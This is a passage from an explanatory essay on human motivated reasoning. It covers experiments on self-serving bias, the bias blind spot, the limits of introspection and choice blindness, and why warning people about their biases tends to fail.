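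Guess and Coppock also point out that the original experiment had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. So people who dismiss a study as badly done may still learn from it.

### Could the disagreement be rational?

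Students who already believed in deterrence had some reason to be suspicious of a study that found no deterrent effect. A physicist who reads a report of a perpetual motion machine will also look for the mistake, and we don't call that wishful thinking. Gerber and Green developed this objection in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), using a formal model of learning that covers both biased readers and readers who follow Bayes' rule, the rule of probability behind the multiplication above.

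Suppose each study has a 50 percent chance of being sound and reporting the truth, and that its result is otherwise a coin toss. A study will then report deterrence 75 percent of the time if the death penalty deters murder and 25 percent of the time if it doesn't. A report of deterrence therefore favors deterrence by a ratio of 3 to 1.

Suppose a supporter is 80 percent confident in deterrence (odds of 4 to 1) and an opponent is 20 percent confident (1 to 4). A study that reports deterrence triples the odds for both, moving the supporter to 12 to 1, or 92 percent, and the opponent to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. A second study that reports no deterrence then returns both to where they started.

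By the rules of probability, the supporter should now give the first study a 53 percent chance of being sound and the second a 13 percent chance. The opponent should give the same figures in reverse. They disagree sharply about which study to trust, even though neither is swayed by a wish or making a mistake in reasoning. The ratings in the death penalty experiment could have arisen this way.

In the model, such doubts stop being rational when the supporter uses them to discard evidence. She distrusts the second study because she already believed in deterrence. If she then throws that study out as unsound and keeps the first, she ends at 92 percent instead of 80. Her belief is stronger only because she used it to discredit the second study. If people regularly did this, supporters and opponents would move further apart after seeing mixed evidence. The direct measurements of opinion suggest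 that they seldom do, at least with these materials.

Much of the other evidence also fails to separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. By the time Princeton's students watched the film, they had had weeks to read in their campus newspaper that Dartmouth had set out to injure their star, so they had reason to expect Dartmouth fouls and watch for them. Edwards and Smith (1996) regarded it as widely accepted that people look more closely at arguments that conflict with their existing beliefs. That scrutiny doesn't always favor what people want, since somebody who expects bad news may well be suspicious of good news.

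This objection applies even to the medical test, although the experimenters decided who got the bad news. Suppose that one person in a hundred has the enzyme deficiency and that the test is wrong 5 percent of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Someone who gets a bad result then has only about a 16 percent chance of having the deficiency, whereas a good result almost rules it out. It is therefore reasonable to repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one. Participants who believed they were healthy had reason to doubt a bad result, apart from any hope that it was wrong.

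Kunda warned that most studies of how people assess scientific evidence had compared groups who might have held different beliefs from the start. She had tried to deal with this in her own experiment, in which participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although the heavy coffee drinkers among them presumably had the same general opinions about coffee as their female counterparts.

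This is better evidence that the wish matters, but the coffee drinkers had still chosen to drink coffee. A healthy woman who has drunk six cups a day for years has some evidence of her own that caffeine does not harm women, while a man who drinks as much does not. To rule out such explanations, an experimenter has to give people a stake they did not already have.

### When chance assigns the stake

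In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had participants recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some advisors learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, while others learned about it only after evaluating them privately. Those who knew from the beginning were more likely to give biased advice.

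Prior beliefs can't easily explain this difference, because the advisors had no history with these investments and the experimenters decided when each of them learned about the commission. Plain dishonesty can't explain it either. All the advisors knew what they stood to earn by the time they made their recommendation, so any who were willing to give a client bad advice for money could have done so regardless of when they learned about the commission.

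The advisors differed in whether they knew about the commission while they were evaluating the investments, much as timing varied in the 1995 experiment with the motorcycle accident. If one investment is safer and the other pays more on average, an advisor who knows from the start that the second carries the commission can recommend it with a clear conscience. An advisor who has already settled on the safer investment has to go against her own judgment to earn the money.

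Research on the wish to be accurate also suggests that motives matter most while people are taking in the evidence. Psychologists can strengthen this wish by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which this made people less prone to certain errors, such as giving too much weight to whatever they read first. It helped when Tetlock told people before they saw the information, but made no difference when he told them afterwards, just before they gave their judgment.

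The timing designs show that a wish can distort how people assess evidence even when different prior beliefs can't explain the distortion, and that some of it goes beyond people knowingly saying what pays. They leave open, among other things, why the advisors who learned of their incentive late were less biased. Gneezy and colleagues attribute the difference to self-deception, which lets advisors serve themselves while thinking of themselves as ethical. But commitment to a first answer may also have played a part, as it may have in the accident experiment.

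The comparison of early and late learners doesn't show which mechanism is at work either. An advisor might spend longer examining the investment with the commission, hold its rival to a stricter standard, or forget the rival's good points. As the arithmetic with odds shows, all of these can lead to the same final judgment. Separating them requires a record of what people look at and remember, such as the recall test in the strike experiments. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) offer a simpler diagnosis that would fit any of the three: people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs.

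Kunda's limit should apply to advisors too. When two investments differ in both risk and return, an advisor can find a respectable reason to recommend either. If one of them paid less in every possible outcome, the advisor would find it much harder to recommend sincerely. Gneezy and colleagues likewise report limits to how far advisors can deceive themselves. The size of the bias in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in another, where the evidence may be clearer.

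These experiments also don't show how much of any existing dispute is due to wishes. An experimenter can assign someone a commission, but not a religion, a profession or thirty years of support for the death penalty. People on opposite sides of an existing dispute differ in what they want, but also in what they have read and whom they trust. The results with the advisors show that a difference in what people want can be enough to shift a judgment, but nobody has found a way to measure how much it contributes to disagreement over the death penalty.

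## The bias blind spot

An advisor who has talked herself into recommending an investment that pays her a commission could still correct for her bias if she suspected it. But people seem to suspect bias in others much more readily than in themselves. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung et al., 2021) cites research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected other doctors' judgment but not their own.

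Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. Researchers measure it by asking someone how much she shows a particular bias and how much other people show it, then comparing the answers. These ratings don't measure how biased she actually is, so she can be badly biased and show no blind spot if she rates herself the same as everyone else. She can also show one when she is right that she is less biased than others.

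The blind spot also differs from general self-flattery. Self-flattery alone would lead people to rate themselves better than others on any embarrassing failing, whether or not they could notice it in themselves. But people tend to rate themselves above average in morality and driving, and below average in computer programming, where a lack of skill is hard to miss.

### Rating oneself and others

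In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and letting self-interest affect one's view of the greater good. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. They rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

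Students at a selective university may well be less biased than the average American, or at least have some reason to think so. The following year, 30 students in the same course therefore compared themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 (5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the classmate). It was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases, including self-serving bias.

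These students also rated three other failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), although the difference could be chance. Pronin and colleagues attribute this to what people can notice in themselves. A student who starts an essay at midnight knows that she has put it off, but she gets no sign when she has judged an attractive speaker too kindly.

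Perhaps people find procrastination less shameful than bias. Pronin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases. Six psychology students had judged how aware people become of each bias and how badly it reflects on them. Travellers rated themselves 0.53 points less biased than the average traveller on the biases that people seldom notice, and about equal on the more noticeable ones. But splitting the biases by embarrassment gave almost the same result (0.61 points for the embarrassing ones and no gap for the others), because most of the biases that people seldom notice were also embarrassing.

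Pronin and colleagues admit that they could not separate the explanations. They suggest that each reinforces the other, because people who notice a failing try to get rid of it and, if they can't, decide that everybody has it and that it is forgivable. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 45 students in Hong Kong and two online samples of 303 and 621 Americans, after publicly registering their hypotheses and methods. The gap across the three samples was *d* = 1.00, where *d* is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gaps, compared with 0.86 among the original classmates. The Hong Kong students were taking a social psychology course and already knew about research on biases in judgment, yet they rated themselves 5.60 and the average student at their university 6.35.

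The replication changed one conclusion. In the two large samples, people also rated themselves as less prone than others to procrastination and the other noticeable failings, with a *d* of 0.34 across all three samples. Thirty students were probably too few to show whether this gap existed. People therefore seem to have some general tendency to flatter themselves, even about failings they can notice. The gap was still larger for biases, as Pronin and colleagues had predicted.

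### Denying a bias one has just shown

Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would recognize the bias in themselves just after showing it. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on three good qualities, such as dependability, and three bad ones, such as snobbery. Seventy-nine rated themselves better than average. On the next page, the students read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and then said how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 24 percent said that such measures would be less flattering than their own ratings, while 63 percent thought their ratings were accurate and 13 percent thought they had been too modest.

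Some of those who stood by their ratings were presumably right. If half of the 91 students, or about 46, really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 must have overrated themselves. Since 19 admitted it, the experiment shows only that at least 14 of the 60 who denied it, immediately after reading about the bias, were wrong.

Even this smaller number depends on everyone meaning the same thing by each quality. People often judge themselves by criteria on which they do well. If one student thinks being considerate means remembering birthdays and another thinks it means keeping the music down, both may be more considerate than average by their own definitions. Asking about objective measures helps, but each student could still imagine a measure that used his own definition.

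When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment, 79 percent of 43 students in Hong Kong and 82 percent of 621 Americans admitted no bias. These figures are close to the original 76 percent, but they include people who had not rated themselves above average and so may have had nothing to admit.

In their last experiment, Pronin and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's bias alongside their own. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, in which they matched 18 photographs with self-descriptions. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that she had scored 14, and told the other that she had scored 6. Both then rated how valid the test was on a scale from 1 to 7. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought it more valid, and the averages in those pairs were 4.53 and 2.13. (Leaving out the other five pairs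 exaggerates this difference, so it is not a clean role effect.)

The students then read that some people think a test is more valid when they do well on it. Looking at both scores and both ratings, they judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In the 15 pairs that had shown the bias, they rated the influence 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

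Most of this gap came from the students who had supposedly done well. They put the influence at 5.00 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves, while those who had supposedly done badly answered 3.60 and 3.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Complaining about a test after failing it may simply look more suspicious than praising one after passing it. The complaints were also more extreme than the praise. (Since the experimenter had invented the scores, the students who complained were nearer the truth about the test.)

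Nobody judged a partner who had received the same score, so the experiment can't separate blindness to one's own bias from suspicion of people who disagree. Pronin and colleagues expected to find both because of naive realism, people's assumption that they see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must therefore be biased.

Still, at least one of these students was wrong. Each of the 30 students judged herself once and her partner judged her once, so both averages describe the same 30 people. If everyone had judged correctly, the two averages would have been equal.

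### When a single rating is right

The same reasoning applies to the surveys. Suppose three classmates have true susceptibilities of 3, 5 and 7 to some bias. If all three judge accurately, they rate themselves 3, 5 and 7, and each rates the average classmate 5. The student at 3 correctly claims to be two points less biased than average, and the student at 7 correctly claims to be two points more biased. The average self-rating is 5, so the group shows no gap between how its members rate themselves and how they rate the average classmate.

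Now suppose that each of them takes a point off her own rating. The average self-rating falls to 4, and a gap of one point appears. The student at 3 is still right to say that she is less biased than average, although she exaggerates by how much. The gap would be just as large if all three rated themselves correctly but thought the average classmate was a 6. In general,

**mean rating of others − mean rating of self = average overrating of others + average underrating of oneself**

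provided that the people doing the rating are the group they are comparing themselves with, or a fair sample of it. A gap in the averages then shows that people have made an error somewhere, but it can't show who made it, or whether they were too kind to themselves or too hard on others.

Counting how many people say they are less biased than average is a less reliable test, because a large majority can be right. If nine people have a susceptibility to bias of 3 and a tenth has 8, the average is 3.5, and nine of the ten are below it. Comparing the average self-rating with the average rating people give "the average person" avoids this problem, since accurate ratings would make the two equal however lopsided the group.

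Stanford students are not a representative sample of Americans, so the gap of 1.44 between their bias ratings for themselves and for the average American may be partly accurate. The gap of 0.80 between their ratings for themselves and for their classmates is better evidence of error.

### A scale for individuals

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues asked whether some people have a larger blind spot than others. They wrote descriptions of 27 tendencies and kept the 14 that worked best together as a scale, including following the crowd, avoiding bad news and explaining one's own results in a self-serving way. Participants rated themselves and the average American on each item from 1 to 7. Each participant's score was the rating she gave the average American minus the rating she gave herself, averaged over the 14 items. On self-serving bias, for instance, the first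 172 participants gave the average American a mean rating of 5.69 and themselves 4.14.

People who claimed to be much less prone than others to one bias tended to claim the same about the rest. When 83 of the participants took the test again eight days later, their new scores correlated 0.80 with their old ones, so the scale seems to measure something fairly stable. Among another 661 people, the average score was 1.48, and 85 percent scored above zero by a margin unlikely to be chance, according to a rather lenient statistical test. Only one person scored reliably below zero. The title of the Carnegie Mellon press release *Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015) therefore exaggerates slightly.

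Scopelliti and colleagues report that people who scored higher on a measure of the bias blind spot tended to ignore other people's advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias. Both results make sense, because someone who thinks other people's judgment is more distorted than her own has little reason to listen to them. She is also unlikely to work at improving her judgment if she thinks it is already sound.

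Researchers cannot randomly assign people a blind spot, however, so some other trait might explain why people who score highly also resist advice. Scopelliti and colleagues checked several traits, including self-esteem and the wish to make a good impression, and concluded that the scale measures something distinct from them. Stubbornness might still explain part of the link between high scores and resisting advice.

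The scale's comparison group is also a problem, because online workers may differ from Americans at large. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, used the same 14 items (each participant answered seven) but asked 653 people to compare themselves with the average respondent to the survey. Participants rated the average respondent 4.73 and themselves 4.20, a gap of 0.53, about a third of the gap Scopelliti and colleagues had found. The two studies' participants came from different places, so the change of comparison group may not explain the whole difference. But Pronin and colleagues' gap also shrank when they replaced the average American with a classmate.

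### What the questions tell people

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions produces much of the remaining gap. A participant reads that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, so she already has an answer when asked how much the average person shows it. The description includes nothing specific about her, so she can rate herself wherever she likes. On this account, she is making a reasonable inference from what the researchers told her and may not have a blind spot.

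If so, ratings of other people should sit above the middle of the scale, and self-ratings should vary more than ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues found that about 74 percent of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, compared with 50 percent who rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more for every bias.

This is weaker support than it looks, because a real blind spot would also lead more people to rate others above the midpoint than rate themselves above it. Individuals also differ from each other more than averages do, so even perfectly accurate people would give more varied ratings of themselves than of the average respondent. A direct test would be to change the wording for some participants and check whether the gap changes.

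The first group of students that Pronin and colleagues surveyed also rated one of their parents, and gave the parent about as low a rating for bias as they gave themselves. That fits Mandel and colleagues' account, because a description of people in general gives little information about one's own parent. Pronin and colleagues thought instead that students were reluctant to claim to be less biased than a member of their family. From the second survey onwards, however, they changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions, to relieve students of any pressure to say that their peers were highly biased. The gap was smaller but still there. In the experiment with the fake test, students also judged a particular partner, whose score and opinion they could see, and still found more bias in the partner than in themselves. The wording probably enlarges the gap in the surveys, but is unlikely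 to be the whole explanation.

### Intelligence and measured bias

Scopelliti and colleagues describe three ways the bias blind spot could relate to reasoning ability. Poor reasoners may have the largest blind spots because they are the least aware of their errors. Good reasoners may have the largest if people who claim to be less biased than others are correct. Or the blind spot may have little to do with reasoning ability.

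West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), as summarised by Mandel and colleagues, studied errors of reasoning such as judging a decision by its outcome. People who reported higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, had larger blind spots, as did people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Scopelliti and colleagues, who studied mostly social biases, found small negative correlations between blind spot size and both reported SAT mathematics scores (−0.13) and performance on the puzzles (−0.23), but no reliable relation with verbal scores.

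People may misremember or inflate their exam results, so Mandel and colleagues tested their participants' reasoning directly. In two experiments, the correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20, so ability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. In the first experiment, the correlation arose because more able people rated themselves as less biased. In the second, more able people rated their own bias about the same as less able people rated theirs, but they rated others as more biased. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot, and if it enlarges the blind spot, the effect is small.

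More able people might also be right to think themselves less biased. To find out, researchers have to compare the ratings with a measure of bias, but, as with the accident file, a single person's answer seldom shows whether she is biased. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues gave each of 404 people one of two versions of six tasks, and measured bias as the difference between the average answers to the two versions. In the task on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number, the average estimate was 190 with one version and 845 with the other.

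Mandel and colleagues then tested whether the two versions produced more similar answers among people who had claimed to be less prone than others to that bias. The answers were more similar for the halo effect, the tendency to think better of attractive people in other respects, but not reliably so for the other five biases, including self-serving bias. With six biases tested, the one positive result may be luck. But a single task is a crude measure of a bias, so the study could also have missed a weak relation.

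The more able participants were less biased on three of the tasks, so they had some reason to rate themselves favourably. But Mandel and colleagues found no evidence that this advantage explained these participants' larger blind spots. West, Meserve and Stanovich had also found that people's blind spots were generally unrelated to how biased they were on the tasks.

Intelligence is even less reason to trust people's judgment when they have a side. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review research on myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge arguments in ways that favour what one already thinks. People in these studies tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this imbalance had very little to do with their intelligence.

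Someone who says she is less biased than most people may therefore be right, but her saying so is poor evidence for it. People don't seem to base their self-ratings on how biased their judgments have been.

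## Why looking inward does not reveal the bias

People who want to know whether they are biased usually start by examining their thoughts. An advisor who wonders whether a commission affected her recommendation goes back over her reasons. They all concern risk and return, and she can't remember thinking about the money while she compared the investments, so she may honestly conclude that it made no difference even if it did.

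The argument for this has two premises:

- A self-serving bias affects which facts people notice and how much weight they give them, usually without their being aware of it.
- Introspection, or looking inward at one's own thoughts, reaches the reasons that result but not the process that selected and weighed them.

If both are true, an honest search will turn up reasons for the judgment and no sign of the bias.

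The experiments on timing support part of the first premise, since advisors gave more biased advice if they knew about their commission while evaluating the investments. An advisor could in principle notice herself skimming the risks of the investment that pays her, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite considerable research suggesting that people typically don't notice, including Ditto and Lopez's work with the fake medical test. The argument doesn't cover people who know what they are doing, such as a lawyer who reads only the documents that help her client and can remember skipping the others.

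### Stockings and detergents

The second premise comes mainly from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment came out of a failed attempt to influence people's opinions of clothing by changing its smell. They noticed that the clothing's position on the table affected those opinions a great deal.

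In the clearest case, researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

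Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. Some of the denials were probably also correct. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of people would have picked the right-hand pair, and they would have been right to say that position didn't influence them. As with the role effect, the comparison doesn't show which individuals were influenced.

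Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments has the same limitation. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Learning the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. On these figures, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. For the rest, the mother's detergent may also have been part of the cause, with the word pair adding just enough influence to change the answer.

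An experiment on first impressions comes closer to self-serving bias. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected these ratings, and thought that these traits had made them dislike him.

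A plaintiff could make the same mistake when reading the accident file. Wanting a large award makes the injuries look worse to her, and she then cites the injuries as her reason for expecting one.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment in anyone. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave participants a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced them.

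The participants' estimates of how the facts had affected their judgments correlated 0.94 with the real effects for her intelligence, −0.31 for liking, and close to zero for sympathy and flexibility. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how facts like these would affect their own judgments, and their guesses closely matched the participants' estimates for all four qualities. The participants therefore seem to have learned little from actually making the judgments.

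On this basis, Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter standard for self-knowledge. A correct report shows introspective awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider with a general description of the situation. This standard is sensible, since someone who says she stopped because the light turned red may only be repeating what everybody knows about drivers. The experiment is less convincing, because each correlation uses only five pairs of numbers and the low ones could be far from the true values. Other psychologists who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have some access to their own mental processes.

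### Explaining a choice one did not make

Because these experiments compare groups, they seldom show that a particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

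Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants gave a reason that could only apply to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while they held a photograph of a solemn woman.

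Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. It suggests that people can give a convincing reason for a choice even when that reason didn't influence it. But some participants may have noticed the switch and said nothing, perhaps because they thought they had pointed to the wrong card or didn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility on 64 people with a computer version of the experiment. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later told participants about the switches and asked which trials were affected. Participants had often noticed switches without reporting them. Their pupils also widened on switched trials whether or not they had reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to report what they have noticed,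 and are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier work suggested.

Their evidence does not quite settle the matter. A widened pupil shows that the nervous system responded to the change, but not that the person knew about it. People who have just heard about a trick may also exaggerate how much of it they saw through. Participants had five seconds to look at each photograph before they explained their choice, and the switches involved no sleight of hand, so they may have been easier to notice than in 2005.

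Still, the original 13 percent is best treated as a lower limit on how many switches people noticed. This matters because someone who notices the switch and invents a reason out of politeness isn't sincerely mistaken about her own mind. The participants in the face experiment also had nothing to gain from either choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* suggests that making a choice more relevant to young people doesn't change the effect, but a choice can be relevant to people who have no stake in the answer. Choice blindness is therefore evidence about the reasons people give for their tastes, and only indirect evidence about litigants or advisors.

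### When people can report their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend some kinds of self-report. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, or what they attended to a moment ago, because it is still in short-term memory. Their reports become unreliable when a question concerns something they never attended to, or comes so late that they have to reconstruct their thinking, because they then fill the gap by inference.

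People can be very accurate when they say aloud what they are doing. Ericsson and Simon describe an analysis by Dulany and O'Connell (1963) of an experiment in which participants sorted illustrated cards and stated the rule they were following. The participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson about how to interpret an experiment by Maier (1931). Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it so that they could catch it while holding the other.

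Fewer than a third of these participants mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody, and all of them credited it with the solution and denied that the useful hint had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson think this suggests that even people who correctly mentioned the useful hint may only have been guessing. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the idea came all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember.

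Both sides can be right about different influences. People can often report a rule they are deliberately following, especially while following it. They are much worse at reporting influences they didn't attend to or that seem implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A stake in the outcome is a plausible influence, and people usually know they have one, but they may never attend to its effect on their judgment.

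Even an accurate report of one's reasoning can miss a bias. A participant in Messick and Sentis's study who imagined working the ten hours herself might say that she set her pay at $35.71 because pay should be proportional to hours, and this might be how she reached the figure. She still wouldn't know whether she would have preferred equal pay if she had imagined the other person working the ten hours.

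Ericsson and Simon point out that participants in experiments can't remember why they behaved differently from people in another condition, because they never made the comparison. A single judge's bias also depends on a comparison, between her actual judgment and the one she would have made without a stake in the outcome.

Suppose a plaintiff in the accident case allows $35,000 for the injuries and $15,000 for lost work, then takes off $10,000 because the motorcyclist was careless. She arrives at $40,000, and she can report each of these amounts correctly. Without a stake, she would have taken off $20,000 for carelessness and arrived at $30,000. Her bias is therefore $10,000, but she can remember only how she arrived at $40,000, because she never made the $30,000 judgment.

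Even if people could recall every consideration and exactly how much weight they gave it, they would still need to know what weight they would have given it without a stake in the outcome. The conclusion that looking inward does not reveal the bias therefore doesn't depend on Nisbett and Wilson's more pessimistic claims about introspection.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds. On this view, the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision process but not part of it, so sceptics blame introspection for missing something it wasn't directed at. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone check herself for bias, because a commission can also affect an advisor's reasoning without appearing in it.

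### Why people trust what they find

None of this yet explains the bias blind spot, which is that people usually rate themselves as less susceptible to bias than others. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain their own judgments as an outsider would, and in their experiments participants and outsiders did give similar explanations. But most people believe that money can sway a person's judgment, so if they explained their own judgments this way, they would suspect themselves of bias as readily as they suspect others.

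Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others partly to an introspection illusion, in which they trust their inner impressions too much as evidence about their own judgment. When people ask whether they are biased, they look for a biased motive or intention. When they judge someone else, they rely more on the person's behaviour and on general beliefs about what influences people. For example, a doctor who has accepted a drug company's gift can remember meaning to do the best for her patients, while her colleague sees only the gift and the prescription.

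According to Pronin, people still showed the blind spot when they had detailed access to someone else's thoughts, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people can't see into each other's minds. They also regarded inner information as more useful for judging their own bias than for judging another person's.

Some caution about other people's accounts of their thoughts is reasonable, because they may leave out the embarrassing ones and a listener can't check. People go wrong when they treat their own thoughts as good evidence that they weren't biased. An advisor may be sure that she remembers no greedy motive, but she would probably remember none whether or not her commission affected her, so not remembering one is poor evidence that it didn't.

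Pronin, Gilovich and Ross add that people often admit to having been biased in the past, and even wonder whether they are biased now. A manager might ask herself whether a colleague's warmth is making her too kind to the colleague's sales plan. She reviews the plan, remembers that the colleague knows the market better than she does, and feels reassured. If she had found a bias, she would have changed her judgment until it seemed right. People therefore mostly hold judgments in which they have found nothing wrong, however many past mistakes they remember.

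Epley and Dunning (2000), as described by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, asked students to predict what they and an average student would do in situations such as a campus charity drive in which supporters bought flowers, then compared the predictions with actual behaviour. Students expected self-interest to affect other people's decisions considerably and their own very little. They generally predicted other people's behaviour correctly but underestimated how much self-interest would affect their own.

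People can also be too cynical about others. Miller and Ratner (1998) found that payment did not affect whether students planned to give blood, but students assumed it would affect their peers' plans. If the students' plans were a good guide to what they would do, they were right about themselves and wrong about their peers. Trust in introspection can explain why people misjudge themselves, but not this mistake about others.

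### Taking disagreement as a sign of someone else's bias

Someone who finds no bias in her own thoughts could still learn from other people's disagreement. Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the other. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either of them. Each person who learns that they disagree should therefore raise her estimate of her own chance of being wrong from 20 to 50 percent.

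People often take disagreement as evidence of the other person's bias rather than their own. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace this to naive realism, the assumption that one sees an issue as it really is. Someone who assumes this will expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with her. If a colleague doesn't, she may first suppose that he has missed something. When she learns that he has read the same material, she is left with the explanation that self-interest, ideology or some other influence has distorted his view.

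Pronin describes two studies that fit this account. In one, American students saw more self-interested bias in the president's decision to invade Iraq if they disagreed with it. In the other, done after the attacks of September 11, 2001, students considered possible responses to terrorism and saw more bias in fellow students whose views were further from their own.

The causation in the first result could also run the other way, because someone who already believes a president is acting out of self-interest has a reason to oppose his war. That explanation is less convincing for the second study, since other students had no obvious personal interest in the choice between responses. Neither result shows that the students were wrong about the people they judged. Some views are more biased than others, and the 50 percent in the example depends on both people being equally reliable. Naive realism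 becomes a problem when the disagreement itself is the main evidence that the other person is less reliable.

Believing that an opponent is biased can also affect how people deal with him. In experiments that Pronin reviews, researchers led people to see suicide terrorists as either biased or objective decision-makers. Those who saw them as biased favoured bombs and ground strikes, while the others favoured negotiation. Pronin argues that such reactions can escalate a conflict, because each side's hostile actions seem to confirm the other's suspicion. A union and a school board might react similarly to each other's choice of comparable districts, each seeing its own list as obvious and the other's as a trick.

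### Teaching people about unconscious influence

If people deny their biases because they trust introspection too much, learning about its limits should make them less confident in those denials. Pronin reports that teaching people how unreliable introspective evidence is eliminated the blind spot. This supports the idea that trust in introspection helps cause the blind spot, since the teaching should not have removed a general wish to look better than others.

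The result may partly reflect politeness, because participants who have just learned that people can't see their own biases can easily guess how the experimenter would like them to rate themselves. It also concerns only how people rate their susceptibility, and Pronin leaves open whether people who have learned this also try to correct for their biases.

People would find it difficult to correct for the bias even if they tried. A plaintiff who accepts that her role has probably pushed her estimate up knows that she should lower it. But she doesn't know whether to take off $2,000 or $20,000, because she doesn't know what her estimate would have been if she weren't the plaintiff.

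## Why warnings fail and what works better

In an experiment included in Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 review, researchers tried to reduce self-serving bias by telling some disputants in the motorcycle accident case about it. According to Babcock and colleagues, these disputants were as biased as the others and settled no more often. They expected the person they were bargaining with to show the bias, but seemed to think they were immune.

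The participants learned from the warning but applied it only to their opponents. A plaintiff who has read that litigants overrate their own cases can use this to explain the defendant's low offer and go on believing in her own figure. Similarly, Pronin's students read about a bias and then denied having just shown it.

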